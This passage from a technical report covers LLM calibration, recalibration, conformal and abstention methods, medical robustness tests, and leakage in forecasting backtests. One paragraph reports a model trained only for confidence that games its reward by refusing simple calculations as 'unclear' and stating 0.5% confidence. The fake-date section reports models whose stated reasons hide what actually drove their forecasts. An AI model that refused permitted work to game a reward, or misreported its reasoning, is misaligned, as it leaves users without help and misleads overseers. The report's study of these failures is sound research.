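| Token probabilities, adjusted for length | 3.0 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Small model trained to spot errors | 3.5 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 28.9 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 3.5 | 25.5 | 12.3 | 20.0 |
| Verbalised confidence | 17.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 | 14.2 |

With a gap of 28 points, a user who wanted to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only about half. The rule can also err in the other direction and flag more answers than the user can check. A separate model trained to spot errors had the smallest gap for GPT-4o-mini on familiar questions and the largest on unfamiliar ones, probably because it had learned signs of error specific to its training questions.

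Distribution shift was not always harmful. For GPT-4o-mini, thresholds for token probabilities and semantic entropy worked slightly better when tuned on maths than on trivia. Verbalised confidence worked poorly with Llama even without a shift. One likely reason is that models repeat a few round figures, so a small change in the threshold can change the verdict on many answers.

### A language model and a statistical model on the same patients

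A confidence threshold doesn't help if the model's confidence barely varies. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 300 hospital admissions. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on 8,000 other admissions. XGBoost was right 82.3% of the time.

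Qwen's confidence depended much more on the form of the prompt than on whether its prediction was right. Given only the patient's data, it was right 49% of the time and identified none of the patients with kidney injury, yet its average confidence was 85.6%. Adding the five features that XGBoost had found most important for each patient raised accuracy to 52% but left average confidence unchanged. Adding four worked examples instead raised accuracy to 68.3% and average confidence to 93.7%. With both the features and the examples, accuracy was 75.3% and average confidence was 93.9%.

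In Dasula and colleagues' study, Qwen, when given worked examples, was right for 65% of the patients about whom XGBoost was most confident and 54% of those about whom XGBoost was least confident. These figures do not quite support the study's claim that the language model fails most when XGBoost is most confident. But Qwen did make errors in a third of the easiest cases, where XGBoost was right 99% of the time, and its reported confidence was still 94%.

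The researchers then trained a second program to estimate whether Qwen was right, using XGBoost's confidence and how much the two models relied on the same features. This lowered the ECE from 0.254 to 0.080 and raised AUROC from 0.53, close to chance, to 0.71. The researchers trained and tested the program on separate patients from the same group of 300, which they had balanced so that about half had kidney injury. A hospital where the condition is rarer would face the base-rate problem again.

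### Recalibrating on local cases and without labels

A hospital can recalibrate a model by recording the outcomes of some of its own patients and fitting a correction to them. Platt scaling, a common method, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

corrected log-odds = *a* × original log-odds + *b*

The base-rate correction is a special case with *a* = 1 and *b* equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the base-rate odds. For the screening clinic, *b* is ln(1/9), or −2.2. Fitting both *a* and *b* to local outcomes can also correct general overconfidence. As long as *a* is positive, the patients stay in the same order of risk, so the correction cannot improve a poor ranking.

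*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) shows how well recalibrating a model for a new task can work. Its open, 9-billion-parameter model gives probabilities for medical questions. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.028 and 0.063 on three tests of exam questions and published case challenges, but 0.286 for predicting deaths in hospital. It still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.926, so the error was mainly in the overall level of its probabilities. A two-parameter correction, fitted to 50 to 200 patients with known outcomes, reduced the ECE to as little as 0.007. The test patients came from the same hospital database as some of the model's training notes, so the ranking might be less accurate at another hospital.

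Fifty cases may not be enough if the outcome is rare. If 2% of patients die, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no deaths. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) found this problem in emotion classifiers moved between datasets. About 50 random examples were nearly enough for one dataset. For another, where the emotions were rare, 25 examples worked almost as well as a full set if they included both positive and negative cases. For a third, more examples barely reduced the error, so a shortage of labels was not the main cause. A difference in what the datasets count as "fear" could produce this pattern.

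Each type of question may need its own correction. A hospital with 100 types of question would need 5,000 labelled cases to have 50 of each. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) describes methods that need fewer labels because they share information between questions. With enough labels, a hospital could also train its own classifier. Iqbal and colleagues found that a small classifier outperformed Jev after training on 100 to 250 labelled examples of hate speech, but on one set of customer requests it did not clearly outperform Jev even with the full training set.

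Recalibration is possible without known answers, though less reliable. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, had models answer each question twice and recorded whether the answers agreed. They used these results to predict the agreement rate from a single answer, and treated that prediction as the model's confidence. One version adjusted the model's token probabilities, and another learned a new score from its activations. The table shows average ECE for open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

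| Method | Maths, same dataset | Maths, other dataset | General and science questions, same dataset | General and science questions, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, no correction | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Adjusted token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |

On maths questions, moving to another dataset removed nearly all the benefit of the learned score and made adjusted token probabilities worse than no correction. On the other questions, both versions kept more than half of their gain. Like other measures of agreement, the method also misses errors that a model repeats every time.

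### Weighted and adaptive conformal methods

Conformal prediction can also use the reweighting applied to the referral letters. When the hospital sets the threshold, each handwritten letter then has a weight of three and each typed letter a weight of one third. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) describes DS-CP, which estimates such weights from numerical representations of the questions. It also describes RAPCal, which relies on the order of confidence scores because shift tends to change the order less than the scores themselves.

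Both methods work only if confidence helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* found that on very difficult biomedical questions, AUROC fell to about 0.5, the same as guessing. A conformal set can still reach its coverage target in such conditions, but only by including almost every option. With four options and no information about which is right, 90% coverage requires an average of 3.6 options. Weights based on the questions also cannot correct for a change in temperature or numerical precision, because the change does not affect the questions.

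Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the threshold after each outcome. It changes its working error rate *α*ₜ by the rule

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − *e*ₜ)

where *α* is the target error rate, *γ* is the step size, and *e*ₜ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger. A success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes cancel one miss, so coverage settles near 90% in the long run, whatever kind of shift occurs. Many sets may miss before the threshold catches up, however, and the method must learn each outcome promptly. A hospital soon knows whether a surge came at the weekend, but it must wait ten years to check a ten-year risk estimate.

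### Rules for abstaining

A hospital that acts only on single answers needs a limit on the error rate among those answers, which conformal coverage does not provide. Suppose a model returns one answer for 60 of 100 questions and several for the other 40. If the larger sets always contain the right answer, the model can reach 90% coverage with ten errors among the 60 single answers, an error rate of 17%.

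Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested rules that directly limit the error rate among accepted answers in *SHIFT-JEV*. They tried thresholds on labelled cases from strictest to loosest, stopped at the first failure, and kept the last one that passed. A threshold passed if they could be 90% confident that fewer than 10% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. A threshold that accepted 100 answers would pass with five errors but fail with six.

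They then changed the conditions, using new subjects, different answer frequencies, requests that no listed option covered, and altered lists of options. Nine changed conditions and three training runs gave 27 tests per model. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded 10%.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Qwen3-0.6B: tests over 10% | Qwen3-0.6B: answers accepted | Qwen3-4B: tests over 10% | Qwen3-4B: answers accepted |
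|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set contains one option | 14 of 27 | 54% | 9 of 27 | 74% |
| Probability of the top option | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Learned risk score | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |

The learned score also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options. This probably helped because the same top probability means something different with 77 options than with two. The 27 tests reused the same questions across training runs, so they are weaker evidence than 27 independent tests.

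The guarantee covers only conditions like those in the labelled cases, and Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts. On bank customers' requests and financial news, even among the 5% of answers in which Qwen3-0.6B was most confident, 30% to 60% were wrong, so no threshold could accept many answers safely. When the researchers removed the right option from the list, making every answer wrong, their full system abstained only about 40% of the time. With a target of 5% instead of 10%, it abstained on almost everything.

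A simple alarm tested by Saeed and colleagues was more successful. It compared how often a model chose each answer with how often the model had chosen it before. The alarm detected 95% to 99% of changes in how often each answer was correct, most of which left the model's confidence looking normal. A hospital could run this check without waiting for outcomes, but the check would not show which answers were wrong.

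### Training models to report their confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards only right answers. Training for calibration adds a reward such as

1 − (*p* − *c*)²

where *p* is the model's stated confidence and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Like the Brier score, this reward favours honest confidence.

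In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two Cohere models in this way, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, using only mathematics data. Each model stated its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The training target for the first figure was the share of several attempts at the problem that succeeded, and the target for the second was whether that particular answer was right. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the second figure before and after training.

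| Test questions | 7B, before | 7B, after | 30B, before | 30B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.022 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.399 |

Much of the gain carried over to new subjects, but the 7B model's error was still three times as high on trivia as on mathematics, and ten times as high on obscure facts. The models answered about 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. By contrast, training that rewarded only correct answers raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on GPQA to 0.609 for the smaller model and 0.400 for the larger one.

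Lower calibration error did not always mean that a model could identify its mistakes. On GPQA, the 7B model's AUROC was 0.584 before training and 0.585 after it. The model became less confident overall without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 30B model improved in both calibration error and AUROC, with the latter rising from 0.626 to 0.731.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, also trained models on mathematics, but asked for their confidence only before they answered. For Qwen2.5 7B, the ECE fell from 0.52 to 0.10 on mathematics, from 0.22 to 0.16 on programming and from 0.58 to 0.26 on factual questions. For a 3B version, the ECE on programming fell only from 0.30 to 0.28.

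A probe trained on the model's activations served as a comparison. For the 7B model, the probe's ECE was 0.12 on mathematics but 0.71 on programming. Because the model got 77% of the programming answers right, overconfidence could account for at most 0.23 of that error, so the probe's confidence must mostly have been far too low. A user who relied on it would have rejected most of the model's correct programs. On factual questions, however, the probe was slightly better calibrated than the trained model.

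Training a model to report its confidence can go wrong if the reward doesn't also favor correct answers. Li and colleagues trained a model first for accuracy and then only for confidence, and it began to refuse ordinary problems. When asked for a simple calculation, it replied that the instruction was unclear and reported 0.5% confidence. Such a model is well calibrated because it reports low confidence in answers that are wrong. Rewarding correct answers at the same time prevented this, and in tests by Finlay and colleagues it kept accuracy within two percentage points of ordinary training.

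### Whether the results apply to leading models

None of these tests used a leading general-purpose model from 2026. GPT-4o-mini was a small commercial model from 2024, and Jev does not write text. The others were open models with at most 30 billion parameters. The arguments about base rates and exchangeability apply to any model, but the size of the errors may differ for leading models.

Larger models did not remove the problem at the sizes researchers tested. Saeed and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B was better calibrated than Qwen3-0.6B, but before any fine-tuning, its expected calibration error (ECE) still rose from 0.084 on familiar tasks to an average of 0.182 after a shift. In tests by Finlay and colleagues, the larger model began with a higher ECE than the smaller one on both trivia and obscure facts.

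Limited access to a leading model also restricts which corrections a user can apply. Confidence training requires control of the weights, and many conformal methods use token probabilities, which several developers no longer release. A hospital can still ask the model to state a probability, record the outcomes and fit a correction to its own cases. This will help little if the stated probability is nearly the same for every patient, as it was for Qwen 2.5 7B. The hospital should therefore first check that right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones.

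## Experiments that alter the question or the case

Recalibration can correct a model's probabilities for a new group of patients, but it doesn't stop the model from giving different advice about the same patient when a doctor repeats or rephrases the question. Researchers test for this by altering the input in a controlled way. Some alterations, such as new wording, should leave the recommendation unchanged, while others, such as removing the correct option from a list, should change it in a known way.

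### Asking the same question again

Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, wrote four short cases about hospital patients for which guidelines give limited direction. Each ended in a yes-or-no question:

- whether to give blood to a man with heart failure whose haemoglobin was 6.9, just below a common threshold of 7
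- whether to restart a blood thinner before sending home a woman whose bleeding ulcer had been treated
- whether to discharge a man recovering from pneumonia despite a small rise in creatinine, a possible sign of kidney injury
- whether to "bridge" a woman with another blood thinner while her usual one is paused for a procedure

In March and April 2025, the researchers ran each case five times on each of six models, in fresh sessions with default settings. One model, OpenEvidence, is a tool for clinicians that draws on biomedical literature. The table shows each model's most common answer and how many of the five runs produced it.

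| Model | Give blood | Restart blood thinner | Discharge | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No, 4 | Yes, 4 | Yes, 5 | No, 5 |
| o1 | Yes, 5 | No, 3 | No, 5 | No, 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No, 3 | No, 5 | No, 4 | No, 5 |
| Grok 3 | Yes, 3 | No, 3 | Yes, 4 | Yes, 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes, 4 | Yes, 4 | No, 5 | No, 3 |
| OpenEvidence | Yes, 5 | Yes, 5 | Yes, 5 | No, 5 |

Of the 120 answers, 18 (15%) went against the model's own majority. With five yes-or-no answers, the worst possible result is a majority of three. Grok 3's majority averaged 3.25, below the 3.4 expected from coin tosses.

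Some of the disagreement between models may also be due to chance. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, the majority of five runs will be "no" about 32% of the time. Six of the 24 majorities in the table were three to two, including the only one in favour of bridging.

In a summary for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the researchers write that six clinicians would probably disagree about these cases too. They were more surprised that the same model gave different answers when asked the same question again, and they advise clinicians to repeat the question or ask more than one model. But they did not test any clinicians on the cases, so the study cannot show whether models vary more than doctors do. The cases were also very brief, and a fuller patient record might have produced steadier answers.

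OpenEvidence never changed its answer, but this does not make its advice safer. It was the only model that failed to mention stroke risk for the woman with the ulcer, although that risk is the main reason for giving her a blood thinner. None of the six models mentioned that the decisions were uncertain.

### Changing the wording, order and format

Rewording a question can change the answer even when the clinical facts stay the same, as Bolla and colleagues found with medical exam questions.

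Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, tested changes of format as well. They gave 11 models 3,154 medical exam questions in seven versions:

1. the original, with four options labelled A to D
2. the correct option always in position D
3. no labels on the options
4. Roman numerals in place of letters
5. an instruction to pick the three wrong options
6. "None of the provided options" in place of the correct one
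7. no options, so that the model had to write its own answer

Correct answers appeared least often in position D in the original datasets, so the second version should expose a model that has learned to favour other positions. One score is the number of questions a model answers correctly in all seven versions, and another is the number it answers the same way in all seven.

Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right in every version. It scores 90% on the first measure if it always misses the same questions, but only 48% (0.9⁷) if its errors fall at random. Cocchieri and colleagues found that models with high accuracy on the original questions often scored low on these measures. Larger models were more reliable, but models with extra medical training were no more robust than general ones.

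Some failures on this test have causes other than a changed judgement. Picking three wrong options requires judging each one, which is more work than recognising one right answer. Scoring errors can also contribute, because the researchers used language models to match written answers to the original options. A medical expert checked 200 of the answers that had no clear match and found that the second of these models had judged about 81% of them fully correctly.

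### Adding details that should not matter

Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* describes an experiment in which researchers added social labels to medical cases. Models recommended CT and MRI scans significantly more often for patients labeled high-income, although income should not affect that decision. They often recommended only basic tests, or none, for patients labeled low- or middle-income. For patients with some LGBTQIA+ labels, models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as the cases justified.

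Irrelevant details are not always easy to identify. *The Medium is the Message* describes tests that alter a patient's gender, the tone of the text, or the spaces between words. Extra spaces contain no medical information, so any resulting change in advice is an error. But gender affects the likelihood of many diseases, and a hesitant description may mean that the patient is unsure about the symptoms. For such changes, someone with medical knowledge has to decide case by case whether the advice should stay the same.

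### Replacing the correct option

A model may do well on a published exam because it has seen the questions before. One way to test for this is to replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the right choice. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, researchers led by Suhana Bedi did this with 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. A clinical expert kept the 68 questions in which the new option was the only correct one. The other 32 were unusable, so larger tests that make such changes automatically may include flawed questions.

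In PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?*, all six models did worse on the altered questions. The drop in accuracy ranged from 8.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to 38.2 for Llama 3.3 70B, a net loss of 6 and 26 correct answers out of 68.

*None of the Others* (2025) reports the same test on general exam questions in English and Spanish. Accuracy fell by between 10% and 92.5% of its original level. It fell least for DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, which both reason at length before answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, lost more than 85% of its original accuracy.

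Some models scored worse than random guessing, which the paper attributes to memorisation and to a learned assumption that "none of the others" is rarely correct. Memorisation alone cannot explain such a low score, because a model that had only memorised the answers and could no longer find them would guess and score about as well as chance. A model that scores below chance must be avoiding the correct option, so the size of the fall exaggerates how much these models depend on memory. Running the same test on unpublished questions, which a model cannot have memorised, would help separate the two causes.

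Whatever the cause, the weakness matters in practice because the right course of action may be missing from the list a doctor gives a model. When Saeed and colleagues removed the right option, small models also usually chose a wrong one instead of abstaining.

### Revealing a case in stages

Exam questions supply all the facts at once, but a doctor usually learns them over hours or days. In 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 models on 29 standard cases, revealing each case in stages. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, medical students scored the answers at each stage against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had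 all the relevant information. The models did poorly on earlier tasks, such as listing the diagnoses that could explain the first symptoms.

An exam with complete information would therefore overstate how much these models can help a doctor who is still deciding which tests to order. But the experiment does not show that spreading the facts over several turns made the answers worse, because the task changed along with the information. Listing possible diagnoses from a few symptoms is harder than naming one when all the results are in. To isolate the effect of the turns, researchers would have to give a model the same facts in one message and in several, then ask the same final question.

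### Changing the frame or the instructions

A description can stress gains or losses without changing the facts. If 90% of patients survive an operation, 10% die, so a model should give the same recommendation whichever figure appears in the question. A fair test has to state the risk in both versions. Otherwise the model may estimate the risk differently in each, because its probabilities for a claim and its opposite do not always add up to 100%. A change in its advice would then not be due to the wording alone.

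Instructions can also affect advice. Kopka and Feufel, in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, gave ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, descriptions of 45 real patients. The models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. Each model answered ten times with each of three prompts:

- The default prompt only asked for a classification.
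- The recognition prompt told the model to look for a familiar pattern and imagine how the chosen action would turn out.
- The hypothesis prompt told it to form an explanation and revise it as it considered more of the facts.

| Prompt | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, self-care cases |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 63.3% | 13.4% |
| Recognition | 67.6% | 29.8% |
| Hypothesis | 66.7% | 24.6% |

Of the 45 patients, 30 needed non-emergency care, 13 could look after themselves and 2 were emergencies. A rule that sent everyone to non-emergency care would have been right 66.7% of the time, so the default prompt did worse than this rule and the best prompt barely beat it. The new prompts helped mainly by making the models more likely to recommend self-care. The study had too few emergencies to provide much evidence on whether this change could be dangerous.

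A short safety reminder can have a larger effect. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment with 20 models in which reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, with a drop in 19 of the models. The models could evidently make safer choices than they did by default, so a published rate of unsafe advice applies only to the instructions used in the test. The experiment used prepared cases and did not measure harm to patients.

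### NOHARM: errors in realistic consultations

The NOHARM test (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) is based on requests that primary care doctors sent to specialists. It measures how often a model's advice could seriously harm a patient if a doctor followed it exactly and did nothing else. The July 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes how the researchers built it:

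1. They selected 100 cases in ten specialties from 4,356 written consultations at Stanford Health Care, then changed details to protect patients' privacy.
2. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a blood test or prescribing a drug. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 actions.
3. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9 for appropriateness and possible harm. The full panel had 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists.
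4. For each case, specialists chose ten altered versions that should not change the advice, for example with an extra item in the patient's medical history. This gave 1,000 variants.

Models give their advice as free text, and another language model compares it with the rated actions. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if the action is rated 9 (for omissions) or 1 (for commissions) and all three physicians judged the possible harm to be severe. If the physicians were not unanimous, the error is assigned a lower level. The ratings cover medical harm to the patient, not costs.

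In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. The researchers cite this advice as an example of a weaker response.

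The next table shows the share of cases in which a system's advice could cause severe harm. The figures come from a chart of the July results in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026). The clinical tools search medical literature before answering.

| System | Type | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA | Clinical tool | 2.9% |
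| Doximity Ask | Clinical tool | 4.8% |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical tool | 5.1% |
| Glass Health | Clinical tool | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | General model | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General model | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | General model | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General model | 15.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | General model | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 15.6% |
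| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General model | 19.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | General model | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | General model | 24.6% |

The differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant. Newer models did not always do better, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

More than 80% of severe errors were omissions. Giving no advice at all would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. Since giving no advice can only cause omissions, just 37% of cases contained an action that was dangerous to leave out. GPT-5.5 therefore missed such an action in at most about a quarter of those cases (8.9/37).

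*IatroBench* (2026) also scores harmful recommendations and harmful omissions separately. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus averaged 0.09 and 0.16 for recommendations, on a scale of up to 3, but 1.13 and 0.79 for omissions. A test that scored only recommendations would have rated them the safest of the six models.

NOHARM's figures do not measure how often patients are injured. The automated judge often counts an action as missing when the advice only implies it, and many omissions are of counselling or follow-up that a doctor might arrange anyway. The physicians who set the standard also worked mainly in academic hospitals. These problems affect the absolute rates more than the ranking.

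The 1,000 variants show how much irrelevant changes affect results. Differences between cases accounted for 50% to 85% of the variation in results. The other 15% to 50% was between versions of the same case and includes random differences between runs, so the added details account for less than that. Because versions of the same case overlap so much, the 1,100 tasks contain about as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated cases. The changes affected the clinical tools less than they affected the general models.

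The researchers also checked for memorisation. They had published 30% of the cases in June 2026, so they built two systems that deliberately exploited the published answers. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed this pattern.

Physicians did not fully agree on these cases either. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within three neighbouring points of the scale 95.5% of the time. When physicians judged whether a model's advice included a given action, they agreed with one another slightly less (kappa 0.784) than the automated judge agreed with them (0.804). In 61% of the cases, the specialists who reviewed them made minor changes to the original consultant's recommendations or added missing details. A competent specialist might therefore also lose points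 on this test.

Having a second model check the advice reduced errors, as long as the final reviewer was a strong model. Scores averaged 2.6 percentage points higher when a model reviewed another model's answer than when it reviewed its own, probably because different models make partly different mistakes.

### Testing whether the stated reasons produced the recommendation

Models usually give reasons for their advice, but those reasons may have had little influence on it. In the case of the woman with the ulcer, all five general-purpose models in the study by Landon and colleagues mentioned her high risk of stroke, but only two recommended restarting the blood thinner, so a doctor could not have predicted a model's recommendation from that reason.

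Researchers can test whether a reason cited by a model affects its answer by removing that reason and asking again. Bolla and colleagues did this with the clinical concepts that models had cited, and the answer usually stayed the same. Cocchieri and colleagues removed more of the evidence, hiding the questions and showing models only the four options. Some large models still chose the correct option more than half the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They must have used patterns in the options, because they had no description of the patient.

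Patient Safety Learning's *The illusion of readiness* (2025) summarises similar tests with medical images. Models often answered correctly after researchers removed the image. When researchers swapped the images for others, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. These results show that a correct answer with a plausible description of the scan is weak evidence that the model used the scan. They do not prove that a model ignores an image when it has one, because it may be able to reach the same answer with or without the image.

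A more precise test would change only the fact that a model cites as its reason. Several models recommended giving blood to the man with heart failure, citing his haemoglobin of 6.9, which was below 7. If this was the real reason, changing the figure to 7.1 should often reverse the advice, and making him a year older should not. Landon and colleagues did not vary the figures, but a hospital could easily vary them in its own cases.

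A model's reasoning can also be wrong in every run. Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against discharging the pneumonia patient in all five runs, and it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. A doctor who checked only whether the advice was stable would have missed this error.

### Training models to give stable recommendations

Lowering the temperature can make repeated answers more alike, but it does not ensure that two phrasings of a question get the same answer. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) note in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* that document search does not ensure this either, because a model can emphasize different parts of the same documents. They therefore trained a model directly for consistency.

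Prabhune and colleagues adapted a form of reinforcement learning that developers have mostly used for mathematics and programming. In the usual form, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The researchers instead grouped prompts that should get equivalent answers, such as requests for advice on a master's degree in AI from "a boy" and "a girl". The score rewarded answers for being informative and for having similar information content across the group.

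The researchers applied this method to a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and report that its recommendations about jobs and investments varied less after training. But they measured information content by entropy, which reflects how varied or unpredictable a text is, regardless of what it recommends. A model could suggest nursing and teaching to a woman, and engineering and law to a man, in answers with the same entropy. To rule out such differences, researchers would need to compare the recommendations themselves.

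Developers who train a model for consistency must also decide which prompts are equivalent. Prabhune and colleagues accept that medical advice should vary with age, other illnesses or pregnancy. A model that learned to ignore such details would pass many tests in which advice should stay the same, but fail when a changed detail called for different treatment. Developers therefore need to include both kinds of case in training and testing. The reward must also favour correct answers, or training could make a model repeat its mistakes more consistently.

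## Backtests and live forecasting contests

Forecasting tests a model against changes in the world that no researcher chose, unlike tests that reword a question. Interest rates, governments and viruses keep changing after a model's training data end, so a question about next month's inflation concerns conditions that the data do not cover. The model cannot recall the answer, and its forecast can later be compared with the actual figure.

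Researchers test how well models forecast in two ways. In a live contest, models forecast events that have not happened yet, and the organisers wait for the outcomes. In a backtest, models forecast events that have already happened, while the researchers withhold later information. Backtests are popular because they give a score immediately, but withholding that information is difficult.

### How later information leaks into a backtest

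The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. In 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100 was an open question. A researcher building a backtest in 2025 could include it because the answer was known by then. But the Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so only "no" could have been confirmed by 2025, and a model that knew the date of the test could infer the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* finds that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed little or no forecasting for reasons like this. Researchers can avoid the problem by including a question only if they could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the date of the test.

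Some researchers write backtest questions from news reports after the events. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, which leaves patterns in the questions that can give away the answers. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such dataset. Many of the questions were also too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024.

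Web search can also leak later information. Search engines can exclude pages dated after a cutoff, but a page can change without its stated date changing. A search for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. The ranking of results can leak information too. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, probably because later events had influenced the search engine's ranking.

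Filtering out pages that mention later events introduces its own bias. If an article pointed to the wrong outcome until its publisher added later news, the filter discards the whole article, and the model never receives the misleading version that a forecaster would have read at the time.

A stricter design freezes the search as well as the questions. Researchers store a collection of articles with reliable dates and let the model search only those from before the forecast date. The search program must not contain information from after that date either, so *Pitfalls* suggests simple word matching or an older ranking model. Every system can then search the same evidence, and other researchers can repeat the test. But an old or simple search program finds less than a live one would, so the test may understate how well a system would do in use.

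The model's own training data may also extend past the stated cutoff. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no information about later events. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. Testing only on events after a model's release date is safer than using its stated cutoff, but it leaves fewer past events to test on.

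### The fake date tests

Few economic figures have been published since the release of any recent model. Many economists therefore backtest a model by asking it to forecast from a past date and telling it to ignore everything it knows about later events. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a working paper from Russia's central bank, examines whether models follow this instruction.

Each prompt gave the latest US figures for the interest rate, economic growth and inflation, and the model had to forecast one of the three a year ahead. One version gave the real date, such as 15 November 2008, and the other gave the same figures with the date 15 February 2030. Both included an instruction to use no knowledge from the three years before the real date or from any time after it, apart from the figures in the prompt. A model that followed this instruction should give similar forecasts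 in both versions, because it would have the same information.

Eliseev and Seleznev did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts per version. They used the open models Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, and all three failed the test for all three economic measures. The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

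The date changed how the models interpreted similar figures. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. In May 2021, the figures were 0.4%, 4.2% and 0%. With the real 2008 date, the models usually treated the figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts than with the fake date. With the real 2021 date, they treated the figures as a recovery and forecast higher growth than with the fake date. The models' explanations did not always reveal the date's influence. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its 2008 forecasts by citing the low interest rate, which sounds reasonable, but it drew a different conclusion from the same rate when the date was 2030.

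A model's forecasts might also depend on the date itself, for example by differing between February and August. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by attaching figures to a range of future dates. They found some sensitivity, including a seasonal pattern in Qwen3's growth forecasts, but the effect was usually much smaller than the difference between forecasts made with real and fake dates.

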